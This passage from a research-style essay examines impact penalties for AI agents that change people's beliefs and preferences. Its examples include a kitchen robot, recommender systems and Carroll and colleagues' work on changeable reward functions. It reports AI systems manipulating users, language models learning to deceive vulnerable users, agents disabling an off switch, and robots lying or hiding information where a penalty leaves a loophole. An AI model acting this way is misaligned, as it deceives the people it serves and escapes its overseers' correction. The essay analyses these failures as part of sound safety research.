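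Klassen and colleagues also wrote the person's possible policies by hand and computed the relevant values in advance. In the checklist at the end of the 2022 paper, they ticked the box for findings that rest on strong assumptions, lack demonstration on leading-edge tasks, or are highly sensitive to settings. They say they designed the scenarios to illustrate properties of the method. The experiments are best read as a worked demonstration that the formula behaves as intended, and they don't yet show how often it would do so in kitchens that weren't designed for the purpose.

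The experiments involve one person, who acts only after the robot has left. With several people, a change that helps one may mislead another, and their aims may conflict. People also disagree about which false beliefs are bad. Klassen and colleagues mention parents who tell their children about the tooth fairy.

Beliefs enter the reward only through the policies, so a false belief that causes the person no loss does not affect the reward. The table has an example in B, where the plain robot moves the dishes to the corner cupboard and the person still believes they are in the right-hand one. Her loss is 0 because she wanted the utensils. Scoring beliefs explicitly, as epistemic preferences do, would count her mistake, but nobody in this group has reported combining such scores with the learned robot in the kitchen.

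Klassen and colleagues discuss an older idea, from 2020 work by Wang and co-authors that was not about safety, of rewarding the robot for keeping a person's beliefs stable. They object that stable beliefs may be undesirable when the world is changing. In the two-cupboard kitchen, a robot with that reward would move the medicine and keep the person from finding out.

### Later work

There has been little follow-up. Klassen's home page, *Toryn Qwyllyn Klassen*, lists papers up to late 2024, and its only later work on people's beliefs is the 2023 paper on planning with epistemic preferences and its workshop version. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, returns to the robot in a shared kitchen. It restates the earlier reward and discusses fairness rules, such as giving more weight to those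 who expect the lowest returns. But its value functions take only the state as input, so it goes back to assuming that people see everything.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), from outside the group, cites both the attainable utility papers and the work on other people's future rewards. Its grid world is based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step, with no reward for a rescue and no explicit penalty for breaking vats. It learns what being trapped is like by getting trapped itself, then estimates the other person's situation by imagining itself in her position. In a layout where the rescue required a detour, it freed the person in 99.7% of the last 100 training episodes, compared with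 3.5% for an agent with only the task reward.

Tong and colleagues call this theory of mind, the psychologists' term for reasoning about what others believe and feel. But the trapped person never moves and has no beliefs that could be wrong. Like the full-sight robot, an agent that imagines itself in someone else's place but keeps its own knowledge would see no harm in moving the medicine without telling anyone.

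## Adding preferences to the state

The robot in the kitchen experiments was unsure what the person wanted but could not change her preferences, whereas an assistant that talks to people every day can change theirs. To penalize such changes, a designer has to make the preference a variable in the state, as earlier models did with beliefs. In the two-cupboard kitchen, adding a variable for whether the person wants her medicine increases the number of states from four to eight.

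Adding a preference variable achieves little by itself. Suppose the medicine stays on the left and the person knows it, so only her preference can vary. Relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.5 for talking her out of wanting the medicine if she won't listen a second time, but only 0.05 if the robot could talk her back into wanting it in one step. These are the same penalties as for a lie about where the medicine is. They would also be the same for persuading a reluctant patient to start taking a medicine she needs, and the designer has no fact that shows which of the two changes is good.

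The person-centred penalty faces the difficulty raised by Turner's pill example. It measures the loss by the person's preferences, so a robot that changes those preferences also changes how the loss is measured.

### Three ways to value the same change

Suppose the robot gets the person to stop wanting her medicine. The bottle is still in the left-hand cupboard, and she still knows it is there. If the robot had done nothing, she would have opened one cupboard to get the medicine, for a value of 0.9. Now she wants nothing from the cupboards, so her preference is satisfied without opening any, for a value of 0.9⁰, or 1. The penalty depends on which preference the designer uses and how the designer assumes she will act.

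| Preference | Conduct | Value under inaction | Value now | Truncated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one she holds at the time | Her own | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Her old one | Her own (she no longer opens the cupboard) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Her old one | The best possible | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The argument for using her current preference is that someone who has changed her mind about a treatment can reasonably object to a machine that holds her to what she wanted last year. But this choice lets the robot cancel the penalty for other damage by persuading her. If it throws the medicine away, she loses 0.9. If it then gets her to stop wanting the medicine, her value rises to 1 and the penalty disappears. A bonus that also counts gains, like the expected-value reward that Alamdari and colleagues tried, would give the robot an extra 0.1 for changing her mind even when it had done no damage.

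Calculating the penalty from her old preference and her new conduct closes that loophole, but it treats every change of mind as a loss, whatever caused it. If a pharmacist asks the robot to tell her that the prescription has ended, and she stops taking the medicine as a result, the penalty is again 0.9, which gives the robot a reason to withhold the message.

If the penalty uses her old preference and assumes she acts as well as possible, it is zero, because the bottle is where it was and she could still fetch it. The robot is then free to argue with her as long as it doesn't remove anything, and the designer doesn't have to predict what she will do. But the robot also gets no penalty for getting her addicted to something else, as long as she could in principle stop.

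For a robot that talks to patients, using a patient's old preference with her actual conduct seems the safest default, and the hard part is deciding which changes to exempt. Recording a deeper preference settles some cases. If she wants to get well and the medicine is only a means to that, then the pharmacist's message changes a belief, which the designer can check against the facts. But preferences can also change without any new belief, true or false. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form their preferences only when asked. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than its death rate, although both descriptions gave the same odds. A robot could use this effect to put someone off her medicine without saying anything untrue.

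### A recommender with a penalty for shifting preferences

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to the programs that choose which videos, posts or products to show people. As in the side-effects papers, the problem is an incomplete reward. A recommender's reward usually measures engagement, such as clicks, and leaves out what happens to the user's preferences. A recommender that plans far ahead can therefore increase its reward by shifting people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

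In their model, the recommender shows the user a slate, which is a list of items, and she picks one. A vector *u* represents her preferences and a vector *x* represents each item. Her engagement with an item is the inner product *x·u*, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The vector *u* is part of her internal state, which changes with every slate. The recommender can't observe this state and has only the record of slates and choices.

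Carroll and colleagues assumed that they knew how a user's choices depend on her preferences, but not how her preferences change. They trained a neural network on past slates and choices to output a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. Training adjusted the network until applying the known choice rule to those preferences made her actual next choice likely. Before deploying a different recommender, the designer can run the network forward with it to estimate what users would come to prefer.

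The penalty needs preferences to compare with, and Carroll and colleagues used two sets, which they called "safe shifts". One is the user's initial preferences, kept fixed. The other is the preferences she would have developed with a recommender that showed her random items, a rough stand-in for having no recommender at all. The distance from either is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\big]$$

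where *x_t* is the item she picks and *u_t* her preferences at that moment. Both terms contain the item she actually picked, so the formula measures how much less her choices would have been worth to the person she was, or would have become. With initial preferences as the safe shift, this is the kitchen calculation that combines the old preference with her new conduct.

Subtracting one third of each distance from engagement gives, apart from a constant factor, the objective that Carroll and colleagues used:

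$$\mathbb{E}\big[x_t \cdot u_t + x_t \cdot u_0 + x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{random}}\big]$$

Carroll and colleagues tested the approach on simulated users, because nobody can directly observe a real person's preferences to check the results. They represented each preference as a direction, given as an angle, and the users' preferences started near 130°. Preferences changed according to an economic model in which people drift towards preferences they expect to be able to satisfy, while giving some weight to their current ones. Users with preferences near 80°, and especially near 270°, chose less randomly, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this built in an incentive to manipulate users.

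The experimenters compared recommenders that optimized only for the next step with recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximize a long-run total, each with and without the penalty. The table gives the average total per user when the experimenters knew the true rules of preference change.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random items | Sum |
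|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next step only, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-run recommender scored best when its items were judged by the preferences users ended up with, but about zero when the same items were judged by users' initial preferences. The penalty raised the score under initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21 and lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call the drop in engagement slight, but it is about 30%.

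The improvement in the sum shows that a recommender can learn to respect the chosen comparison, but not that the comparison is the right one, because the penalized recommender was trained to maximize that sum. The last row also shows a drawback for the user. The items were worth 6.21 by her initial preferences but 5.28 by her current ones, so the recommender served her current preferences less well.

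When the recommenders trained inside the learned model instead, the penalized one still came out ahead, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36 for the manipulative one. The learned model estimated the manipulative recommender's sum at 7.17, more than twice its true value. It ranked the two correctly, which is enough for choosing between them but not for judging how well the manipulative one performs.

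These 2022 results come from simulated people. Carroll and colleagues warn that real preferences probably change in more complicated ways, partly through beliefs about the world, and that a preference inferred from clicks does not capture what someone wants in the long term. Later work has mostly extended the modelling. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes how to model preference change by borrowing a model from the literature or learning one from data. It also cites a 2023 method that learns which outside factors change people's preferences but does not focus on shifts caused by the recommendations. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) finds that adding a penalty for harm may not change the optimal recommendations if the designer ignores how preferences respond to them. Its own model includes this response, but it proves that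 the most natural algorithm for that model can give arbitrarily poor results. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) adds a social network and calculates how far opinions drift under different policies in the short and long run.

### Reward functions that change

The recommender study used three sets of preferences and gave them equal weight. Two years later, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asked whether any choice of weights could be right in general. They defined a dynamic reward Markov decision process, which contains the usual states and actions plus a set Θ of "cognitive states". Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function *R_θ*. The transition function

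$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

gives the probability of the next physical state and the next cognitive state together, so that one action can change both.

A cognitive state includes anything that affects how a person rates what happens, such as her beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief, or no longer wanting breakfast after eating it, should generally not count as a change of reward function, but they admit that such things are hard to separate from preferences. The separation matters in the kitchen example. If the variable records whether the person wants her medicine now, it changes as soon as she takes it, so a penalty on changing it would discourage the robot from bringing her the bottle. The designer would have to record something more lasting, such as wanting one dose a day.

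In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. In his natural state, Bob rates each step without the theories at 10 and each step with them at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates steps with them at 100 and steps without them at −100. Doing nothing for one step returns him to his natural state. No policy is best by both sets of ratings, a situation Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

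The usual training objectives resolve this ambiguity without anyone deciding how. A recommender that maximizes clicks adds up the ratings the user gives at each moment. If it shows Bob conspiracy theories for three steps, his ratings are −100, 100 and 100, which total 100, while leaving him alone totals 30. Converting him is the best policy over any period longer than two steps. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's comparisons of finished answers, comes closest to using the person's final preferences. Under those preferences, converting Bob scores higher even over a single step, by 100 to 10.

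Learning a person's preferences first and then optimizing them protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the optimal policy is to keep him one and to pull him back if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

They also prove that, when a system maximizes ratings given at each moment, planning far enough ahead can make influencing the person the best policy. The proof covers a person with two possible reward functions and a deterministic, irreversible switch from one to the other. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the switch than without it, every optimal policy causes the switch when the planning period is long enough, because influencing the person lowers the reward once but the gain recurs at every step. In the kitchen example, suppose each day is worth 0.9 if the person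 wants her medicine and 1 if she doesn't, and persuading her not to want it subtracts 2 once. After 20 days, the robot's total reward is higher than it would have been without persuading her.

Shortening the planning period removes only some of these incentives. A recommender that looks one step ahead still offers clickbait, which earns a click now but disappoints the user later, while one that looks further ahead can learn to avoid it. The 2022 results fit this pattern, since the recommender that looked one step ahead also moved users away from their initial preferences, though less than the long-run one did.

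Some experimental evidence suggests that language models learn such behavior. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained models on simulated user approval, such as thumbs-up ratings. The models reliably learned manipulation and deception. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. This would barely increase an impact penalty that averages over users. If each vulnerable user loses 0.9 and the others lose nothing, the average loss is 0.018.

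### Which preferences should count

Since θ is now part of the state, a single reward function can take it as an input, but Carroll and colleagues argue that this changes little. The obvious such function evaluates each step by the person's preferences at that step, which is the objective that leads to Bob's conversion. Any other choice leaves open which θ to use for the evaluation.

They compared eight objectives, several of them close to existing methods. The table shows how each one affects Bob and Derek, a character they adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek longs to be a poet, but if his AI assistant encouraged him to become one, he would come to hate it.

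| Objective | Preferences that rate each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those he has at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final | Those he has at the end | Converts him | Encourages him until the last step |
| Initial | Those he has at the start | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had under inaction | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
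| Constrained real-time | Those he has at that step, with no influence allowed | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | Those he has now, one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Privileged | One set that the designer picks | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Unambiguous desirability | All those he could come to have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

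Carroll and colleagues list their own 2022 study under natural shifts. Using the preferences Derek would have had without the assistant does not stop the assistant from changing him, because those preferences favour the life he will hate.

Leaving people alone is not always right either. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but is glad of them once she is energized. Her ratings and transitions have the same numbers as Bob's, so under any objective the AI either converts Bob and nudges Diana or does neither. Many people would want the AI to treat the two differently. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone may not determine the right answer. One reply is that the model is incomplete and should include whatever makes Bob's case different. They accept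 this in principle but doubt that anyone could write all of it down for a system that deals with many kinds of people and topics.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that when people's moral preferences shift over time, whether the shift should count depends on why it happened. A designer should count changes that reflect careful deliberation but might ignore others. A penalty that followed this advice would need a state that records both the person's preference and how she came to it.

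Unambiguous desirability is the most cautious of the eight objectives. A policy π qualifies only if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

which means that every set of preferences the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that qualify, the designer picks one that no other qualifying policy beats, meaning one that is as good by every set and better by at least one. The robot may not talk the person out of her medicine, because she loses 0.9 by her old preference. It may not pass on the pharmacist's message either, if her preference for the medicine is all that the model records.

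Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always satisfies this objective, so an AI following it would often do nothing. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but the objective sometimes favours acting. In one of their examples, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can raise his target by making him anxious about dehydration. Under unambiguous desirability, it worries him until he aims for three and so drinks two. Carroll and colleagues mark this outcome as hard to assess, and it shows that even unanimous approval can favour a questionable way of changing someone.

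Kanwal and Tran propose a limit on how far an AI system may move people's preferences. They keep separate variables for the world, the person's preferences and her beliefs. At each step they measure

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

where π₀ is a baseline policy and *d* a distance between average preferences under the two policies. This distance may not exceed a fixed amount at any step, and its total over time may not exceed a budget. Unlike an impact penalty, a limit of this kind does not give way when the reward for the task is large enough. Because the formula compares averages, though, it can miss influence that works in opposite directions. A system that makes half its users love something and the other half hate it might leave the average where it was. Measuring the distance for each person and then averaging would fix this.

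They add other limits, including one that forbids the system from increasing factual errors in beliefs on which preferences depend. This would stop a robot from putting the person off her medicine by calling it poisonous, but not by citing an accurate, selectively chosen death rate. Another limit concerns conflict between layers of preference, which range from passing wants to lasting values. If the robot removes her wish for the medicine but she still cares about her health, the two layers conflict, and the designer can detect the change without deciding whether her old or new wish has priority. A robot that also weakened her concern for her health would pass this test. Kanwal and Tran ran no experiments and left the choice of distance, budget and baseline to others.

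## Choosing the baseline when minds change on their own

Kanwal and Tran's limit on preference change needs a baseline policy, and every other penalty described so far needs a baseline of some kind. That choice was easy in the kitchen example because almost nothing there changed unless the robot acted. But people learn things from letters and neighbours, forget things, and change their minds whether or not an agent acts. A penalty on mental change has to separate the changes the agent caused from those that would have happened anyway, and the usual baselines do this differently.

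### Comparing with the starting state

Krakovna and colleagues built the Sushi environment to show what goes wrong when a penalty compares the present with the starting state. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the conveyor belt. If it leaves the dish alone, the diner eats it, and this can't be undone. With the starting state as the baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish away. They scored 0 on a scale where 1 is optimal, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With either inaction baseline, agents scored close to 1 under every penalty.

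The future-task reward has the same weakness if it lacks a reference agent. In the 2020 experiments of Krakovna and colleagues, the exact version interfered with the dish once per episode without a baseline policy and never with one. When a neural network estimated the values, the rates were 0.64 without a baseline policy and 0.05 with one. Krakovna and colleagues define an agent as having an incentive to interfere if some policy earns more than the baseline policy when the task reward is set to zero, leaving only the auxiliary reward.

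A piece of news can take the place of the dish. A notice hangs in the hall, and the person is about to read it. Once she has read it, she cannot unlearn what it says. There are two states, one in which she doesn't know the news and one in which she does, and reachability is undiscounted. The robot can hide the notice and put it back, so until she reads it both states are reachable. Afterwards only one is, and the penalty with the starting-state baseline is

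$$d_{RR} = \tfrac12\big[(1-0)+(1-1)\big] = 0.5$$

If the robot hides the notice, the penalty is 0. The robot gains by keeping her uninformed, for the same reason the agent gained by taking away the diner's food.

Suppose the state records whether she knows each of ten separate facts, which gives 1,024 states. The first fact she learns makes half of them unreachable and adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second adds 0.25, and by the tenth the total is 0.999. The robot therefore has the strongest reason to block whatever she would learn first, however trivial it is.

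Discounting does not help. Krakovna and colleagues work through a two-state example like the notice case, using the future-task reward without a baseline policy. Interfering earns more reward whenever *F(0)* > (1 − γ)·*F(1)*, where *F(0)* is the probability that a future task requires the original state and *F(1)* the probability that it requires the new one. With γ = 0.9, the robot leaves the notice alone only if tasks that require her to know the news are at least ten times as likely as tasks that require her not to. If the two are equally likely, hiding the notice raises the later part of the bonus from 0.45β to 0.855β.

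The capped bonus that Klassen and colleagues propose also uses the starting state for comparison. This made no difference in their kitchen, where only the robot acted before the person came in. It would matter if her son moved the medicine to the right-hand cupboard while the robot was cooking and forgot to tell her. Her value would fall from 0.9 to 0.81, but the cap would stay at 0.9. The robot could recover the 0.09 by telling her about the move or by putting the medicine back. Telling her is helpful and undoing her son's decision is interference, but the bonus rewards both equally. With an inaction baseline, the cap would be 0.81, and the robot would have no reason to do either.

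### Comparing with inaction from the start

Under the inaction baseline, the robot incurs no penalty when she reads the notice, because she would have read it anyway. The penalty for hiding the notice depends on the deviation measure. From the baseline, the robot could reach only the state in which she knows the news. With the notice hidden, it can reach that state or keep her from knowing, so it has gained an option. Truncated difference ignores gains and assigns no penalty, while absolute difference counts this gain as 0.5.

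| Baseline and measure | She reads the notice | Robot hides the notice | Robot tells her a fact she would not have learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state, truncated or absolute | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Inaction, truncated | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Inaction, absolute | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Krakovna and colleagues found the same split in a physical test, where an agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents using the truncated versions of relative reachability and attainable utility disabled the switch, while agents using the absolute versions left it alone. Hiding the notice resembles disabling the switch because both prevent an event that would have reduced what the agent could bring about.

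Absolute difference therefore protects her from a robot that hides things, but the last column shows a problem for both measures. Telling her something she would not otherwise have learned incurs a penalty of 0.5, because the robot can no longer reach the state in which she doesn't know it. An assistant whose job is to answer questions would incur this penalty for almost every useful answer.

The person-centred penalty handles these cases better. If the notice says the medicine is now on the right, the penalty for hiding the notice is 0.09 if she tries both cupboards and 0.9 if she gives up after one. There is no penalty if she reads the notice, or if the robot tells her about a move she would have missed, because telling her leaves her better off than the baseline. This works only for news that bears on a goal in the designer's list. If the list contained only medicine, the robot could hide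 a letter from an old friend without penalty.

The inaction baseline also has a known failure, which the 2019 paper demonstrates in its Vase environment. A conveyor belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will break, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase is a departure from the baseline, and the agent receives a penalty at every remaining step. Agents with discounted relative reachability took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt, scoring 0. Absolute differences led to the same behaviour. Undiscounted relative reachability with a truncated difference did not, because removing the vase is reversible and so incurred no penalty.

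A robot that delivers messages could behave in the same way. Her son moves the medicine to the right and asks the robot to tell her. The robot gets a single reward for delivering the message. Without the robot, she would have kept believing the medicine was on the left. With γ = 0.9, the state after the message is one step from the baseline, so the robot receives a penalty of 0.0475β at every later step. It can end this penalty by telling her that it made a mistake and the medicine is on the left after all.

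Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete, not just for the act that completes it. They argue that a designer can reasonably rely on the task reward to specify which effects belong to the task, even though it cannot list everything the agent should avoid. In the messenger example, the robot would be rewarded at each step when the messenger knows where the medicine is. If that reward is 1, taking the message back loses more reward than it saves in penalties for any β below about 21. The designer then has to include the messenger's belief in the reward as well as in the state, and has to reward only a true belief. A reward for believing "on the right" would give the robot an incentive to keep her mistaken if the son later moved the medicine back.

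### Delayed effects and the open door

The stepwise inaction baseline removes the reason for offsetting, because it penalizes the agent for each change once, at the step when the agent makes it. Every penalty did well in the Vase environment with this baseline. It handles delayed effects poorly, so designers add inaction rollouts.

Turner and colleagues compared the two rollouts at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues add up the whole future, with a weight that shrinks over time:

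$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\big(s_{t+k}\big)$$

Here *V_x* is the value for one source of value *x*, such as the reachability of one state, and the states after *s_t* are those that follow if the agent does nothing. When γ is 0.9, an effect that appears ten steps later counts at 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its full weight. If the robot takes a step every few seconds, a remark that misleads someone next week would count for almost nothing.

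Rollouts can also remove an agent's reason to prevent damage, a problem unrelated to discounting. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent must open the door of a house to go to a store. If the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. The rollout predicts this, so the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it plans to close the door behind it. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no penalty and the agent has no reason to close it. Comparing with inaction from the start, where the agent is still indoors and the vase is intact, does give it a reason to close the door.

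A misleading remark works like the open door. Suppose the robot's errand includes telling the person, truthfully, that it has put the things from the pharmacy in the right-hand cupboard. It means some plasters, but she concludes that her medicine is there too. One more sentence would prevent the mistake. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the robot is penalized for her wrong conclusion when it makes the remark. After that, the default is silence, which leaves her mistaken. Saying nothing therefore adds no penalty, while correcting her moves the state one step away from the default and adds a penalty of 0.0475β. Under the inaction baseline, the robot is penalized for her mistake at every step until it corrects her.

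Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing with inaction from the start for this reason. The same comparison made the messenger take back its message, and they acknowledge that some offsetting is desirable and some is not. Correcting a misunderstanding is desirable. Offsetting is undesirable when it undoes an effect that was part of the task, but the penalty contains no information about which effects were. The case for this baseline seems stronger for beliefs than for objects, because misunderstandings are common and usually easy to correct soon after they arise.

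Chance makes any inaction baseline harder to apply. In another case from the 2020 paper, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere when the person would break the vase, and should not break it itself when the person wouldn't, so its effects should be compared with what would have happened on that particular occasion. Averaging over all occasions gives the wrong incentives. If a person looks at the notice board one day in ten, averaging gives a robot that hides the notice a penalty of 0.05 under the absolute difference. On the day when she would have looked, the penalty should be 0.5. In a simulator, the programmer can fix the random numbers and rerun the episode without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator, and a real person's day cannot be rerun.

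### What doing nothing means in a conversation

Krakovna and colleagues question their own baseline using the example of driving, which has no equivalent of the do-nothing action in grid worlds. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so the penalty ignores coffee that the agent spills in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest "following the road" as a better default but note that such defaults are hard to define for every task at once. In 2020 they left the choice of baseline policy outside the scope of their method, but said that the policy should represent what happens by default, which need not be safe.

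An assistant in conversation is in a similar position because people draw conclusions from whatever it does. In an example from Klassen and colleagues, someone sees you pick up your car keys and infers that you are going out. Silence can be just as informative. Suppose the person in the kitchen asks the robot whether her medicine is still on the left. Her son has moved it to the right, but the robot lies and says yes. She opens the left-hand cupboard and then the right, which gives a value of 0.81. The person-centred penalty for the lie depends on what would have happened if the robot had done nothing.

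| Meaning of doing nothing | Cupboard she would have opened first | Her value | Penalty for the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is silent and she takes this as a no | Right | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| The robot is silent and she thinks it did not hear | Left | 0.81 | 0 |
| The robot was never switched on and she asks her son | Right | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| The robot was never switched on and she asks nobody | Left | 0.81 | 0 |

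In two of the four rows, the lie carries no penalty because she would have been wrong anyway, just as the spilled coffee carries none because of the crash. Lies that confirm someone's existing false belief will often go unpenalized for the same reason. A direct score for misconceptions, as used for epistemic preferences, would count her mistake in every row, whether or not the robot caused it.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, take inaction to mean that the AI was never turned on. To give this event a probability, they imagine that the signal that starts the AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Call the event that the signal gets through *X*. The penalty compares the world given *X* with the world given that *X* did not happen. One version describes the world *w* by the values *V_w* of a very large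 number of variables and takes the biggest difference in probability:

$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|$$

If the only variable is whether the person knows the news on the notice, and having the AI on raises her chance of knowing it from 0.1 to 0.9, the penalty is 0.8. The penalty is also 0.8 if the chance falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so this measure, like an absolute difference, treats informing and concealing alike.

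The world in which the switch fails is a strange baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein note in a footnote that people would question their probability estimates and would probably try turning the AI on again. They suggest possible fixes but don't work them out. For an assistant, the literal baseline is a world where the user finds it unavailable and restarts it, or asks another assistant, which might give the same answer. Designers usually have in mind a person who carries on as though the assistant had never existed, which has to be a deliberate fiction. The recommender study's comparison with random recommendations was a fiction of this kind.

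Armstrong and Levinstein also propose keeping the AI in a box meant to hide whether it is active, so that any visible effect comes from its decisions and not from its existence. A conversational assistant cannot work in such a box, because its users have to read its replies. Armstrong and Levinstein exclude variables that depend too directly on *X*, such as the AI's own electricity consumption. Applied to minds, this would exclude a person's belief that the assistant is running, and probably her opinion of it. The designer would then lose a variable that the penalty needs, because the person's trust in the assistant determines whether a correction will work.

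### Effects that pass through other people

When other people act in the agent's environment, an agent that is penalized for every change, whoever makes it, has a reason to stop them from changing things. Turner named this problem "clinginess", and the Sushi agent with the starting-state baseline has it. If the agent is penalized only for the changes it makes itself, it can get somebody else to make them. Suppose the robot wants the medicine on the right because its errand would go faster. It could mention to the son that the left-hand cupboard seems damp, and let him move the medicine.

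Whether the robot is penalized for this depends on how the baseline treats the son's reaction. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the son would have left the medicine alone, so the penalty is the 0.09 that his mother loses if nobody tells her. The stepwise baseline without rollouts gives no penalty when he acts, because by then he would move the medicine even if the robot did nothing. Rollouts help only if the model predicts how he will respond to the remark. If a designer excludes human actions from the penalty on the ground that people are responsible for their own choices, the robot can get people to act for it without being penalized.

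Counting the son's reaction also creates a bad incentive. He might have good reasons for the move, but the robot would still be penalized for it, so it has an incentive to talk him out of it or to avoid telling him anything he might act on. Turner thought the trade-off might be fundamental, and asked how a measure free of value judgments could distinguish a robot that makes someone break a vase at gunpoint from one that does something after which the person decides to break it. He later argued that attainable utility avoids the problem because it tracks what the agent itself can achieve, not every effect on the world. That argument applies less well when the penalty measures what the person can get, because anyone who affects her options then affects the penalty.

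Recording the son's beliefs about the cupboard in the state would partly solve this problem. The penalty can then cover the robot's remark but not the son's decision. Only a false remark about damp would count as creating a misconception. The penalty would still miss true remarks chosen for their effect, and the designer would need belief variables for everyone the robot might speak to.

Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that accidentally affects an election through one person. It makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter, who picks Alice over Bob partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins by that one vote. They say this should not count as a high impact, because any number of small events could have swung an election that close. They would count only effects that the AI can predict in advance. An assistant that knew its user well enough to foresee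 the effect of the apricots would therefore be penalized for serving them. The robot in the kitchen received a smaller penalty for a lie if it was more persuasive, but here a better predictor receives a larger penalty, which is the right direction for an agent that might steer people on purpose. The penalty then depends on the agent estimating its own influence honestly.

### Rewards for keeping beliefs stable

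A designer could avoid some of these questions by asking the robot to leave people's beliefs as they are. The stability reward that Wang and co-authors considered in 2020 does this, and it is in effect a starting-state baseline applied only to beliefs. It works fairly well when the world doesn't change, because the robot has no reason to lie if lying would change a belief. But it fails when the world changes, as Klassen and colleagues objected. The robot would hide the notice, and it would even gain by lying to her if she began to suspect the news.

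Using inaction instead of the starting state as the baseline solves only part of this problem. The robot would then leave the notice alone, because she would have read it if the robot had done nothing. But if the robot moves the medicine without telling her, she will still believe it is on the left, just as she would have otherwise. Her belief matches the baseline, but the robot has made it false. Comparing only her beliefs in the two worlds misses this, so the designer has to compare how accurate her beliefs are in each.

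Some recent robots are instead designed to influence people's minds. Zahedi, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026) model a person's prosociality as a hidden state that changes over repeated interactions, and their robot learns to infer it and to influence it by helping and signalling. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) describes a robot that weighs building trust against influencing what a person believes. One version switches to pure influence when its success rate over the last five episodes falls below 60%, or when the person's belief suggests that she expects yielding, and returns to building trust once neither condition holds. A stability reward would work against both robots. Because their designers intend the change of mind, it is not a side effect. An impact penalty would have to exempt it while still covering other beliefs that the robot's signals might disturb, such as what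 the person expects from the next robot she meets.

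## Testing an extended penalty

Once a designer has chosen the mental variables, the person whose losses count and the baseline, they can test the combination in the two-cupboard kitchen before using it anywhere larger. The kitchen is small enough to compute every penalty exactly, and the designer knows what the simulated person believes. Five tests catch failures that published formulas or baselines produce in this kitchen. A penalty that passes all five may still be unsafe, but one that fails with a handful of states is unlikely to do better with millions.

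### Five tests in the kitchen

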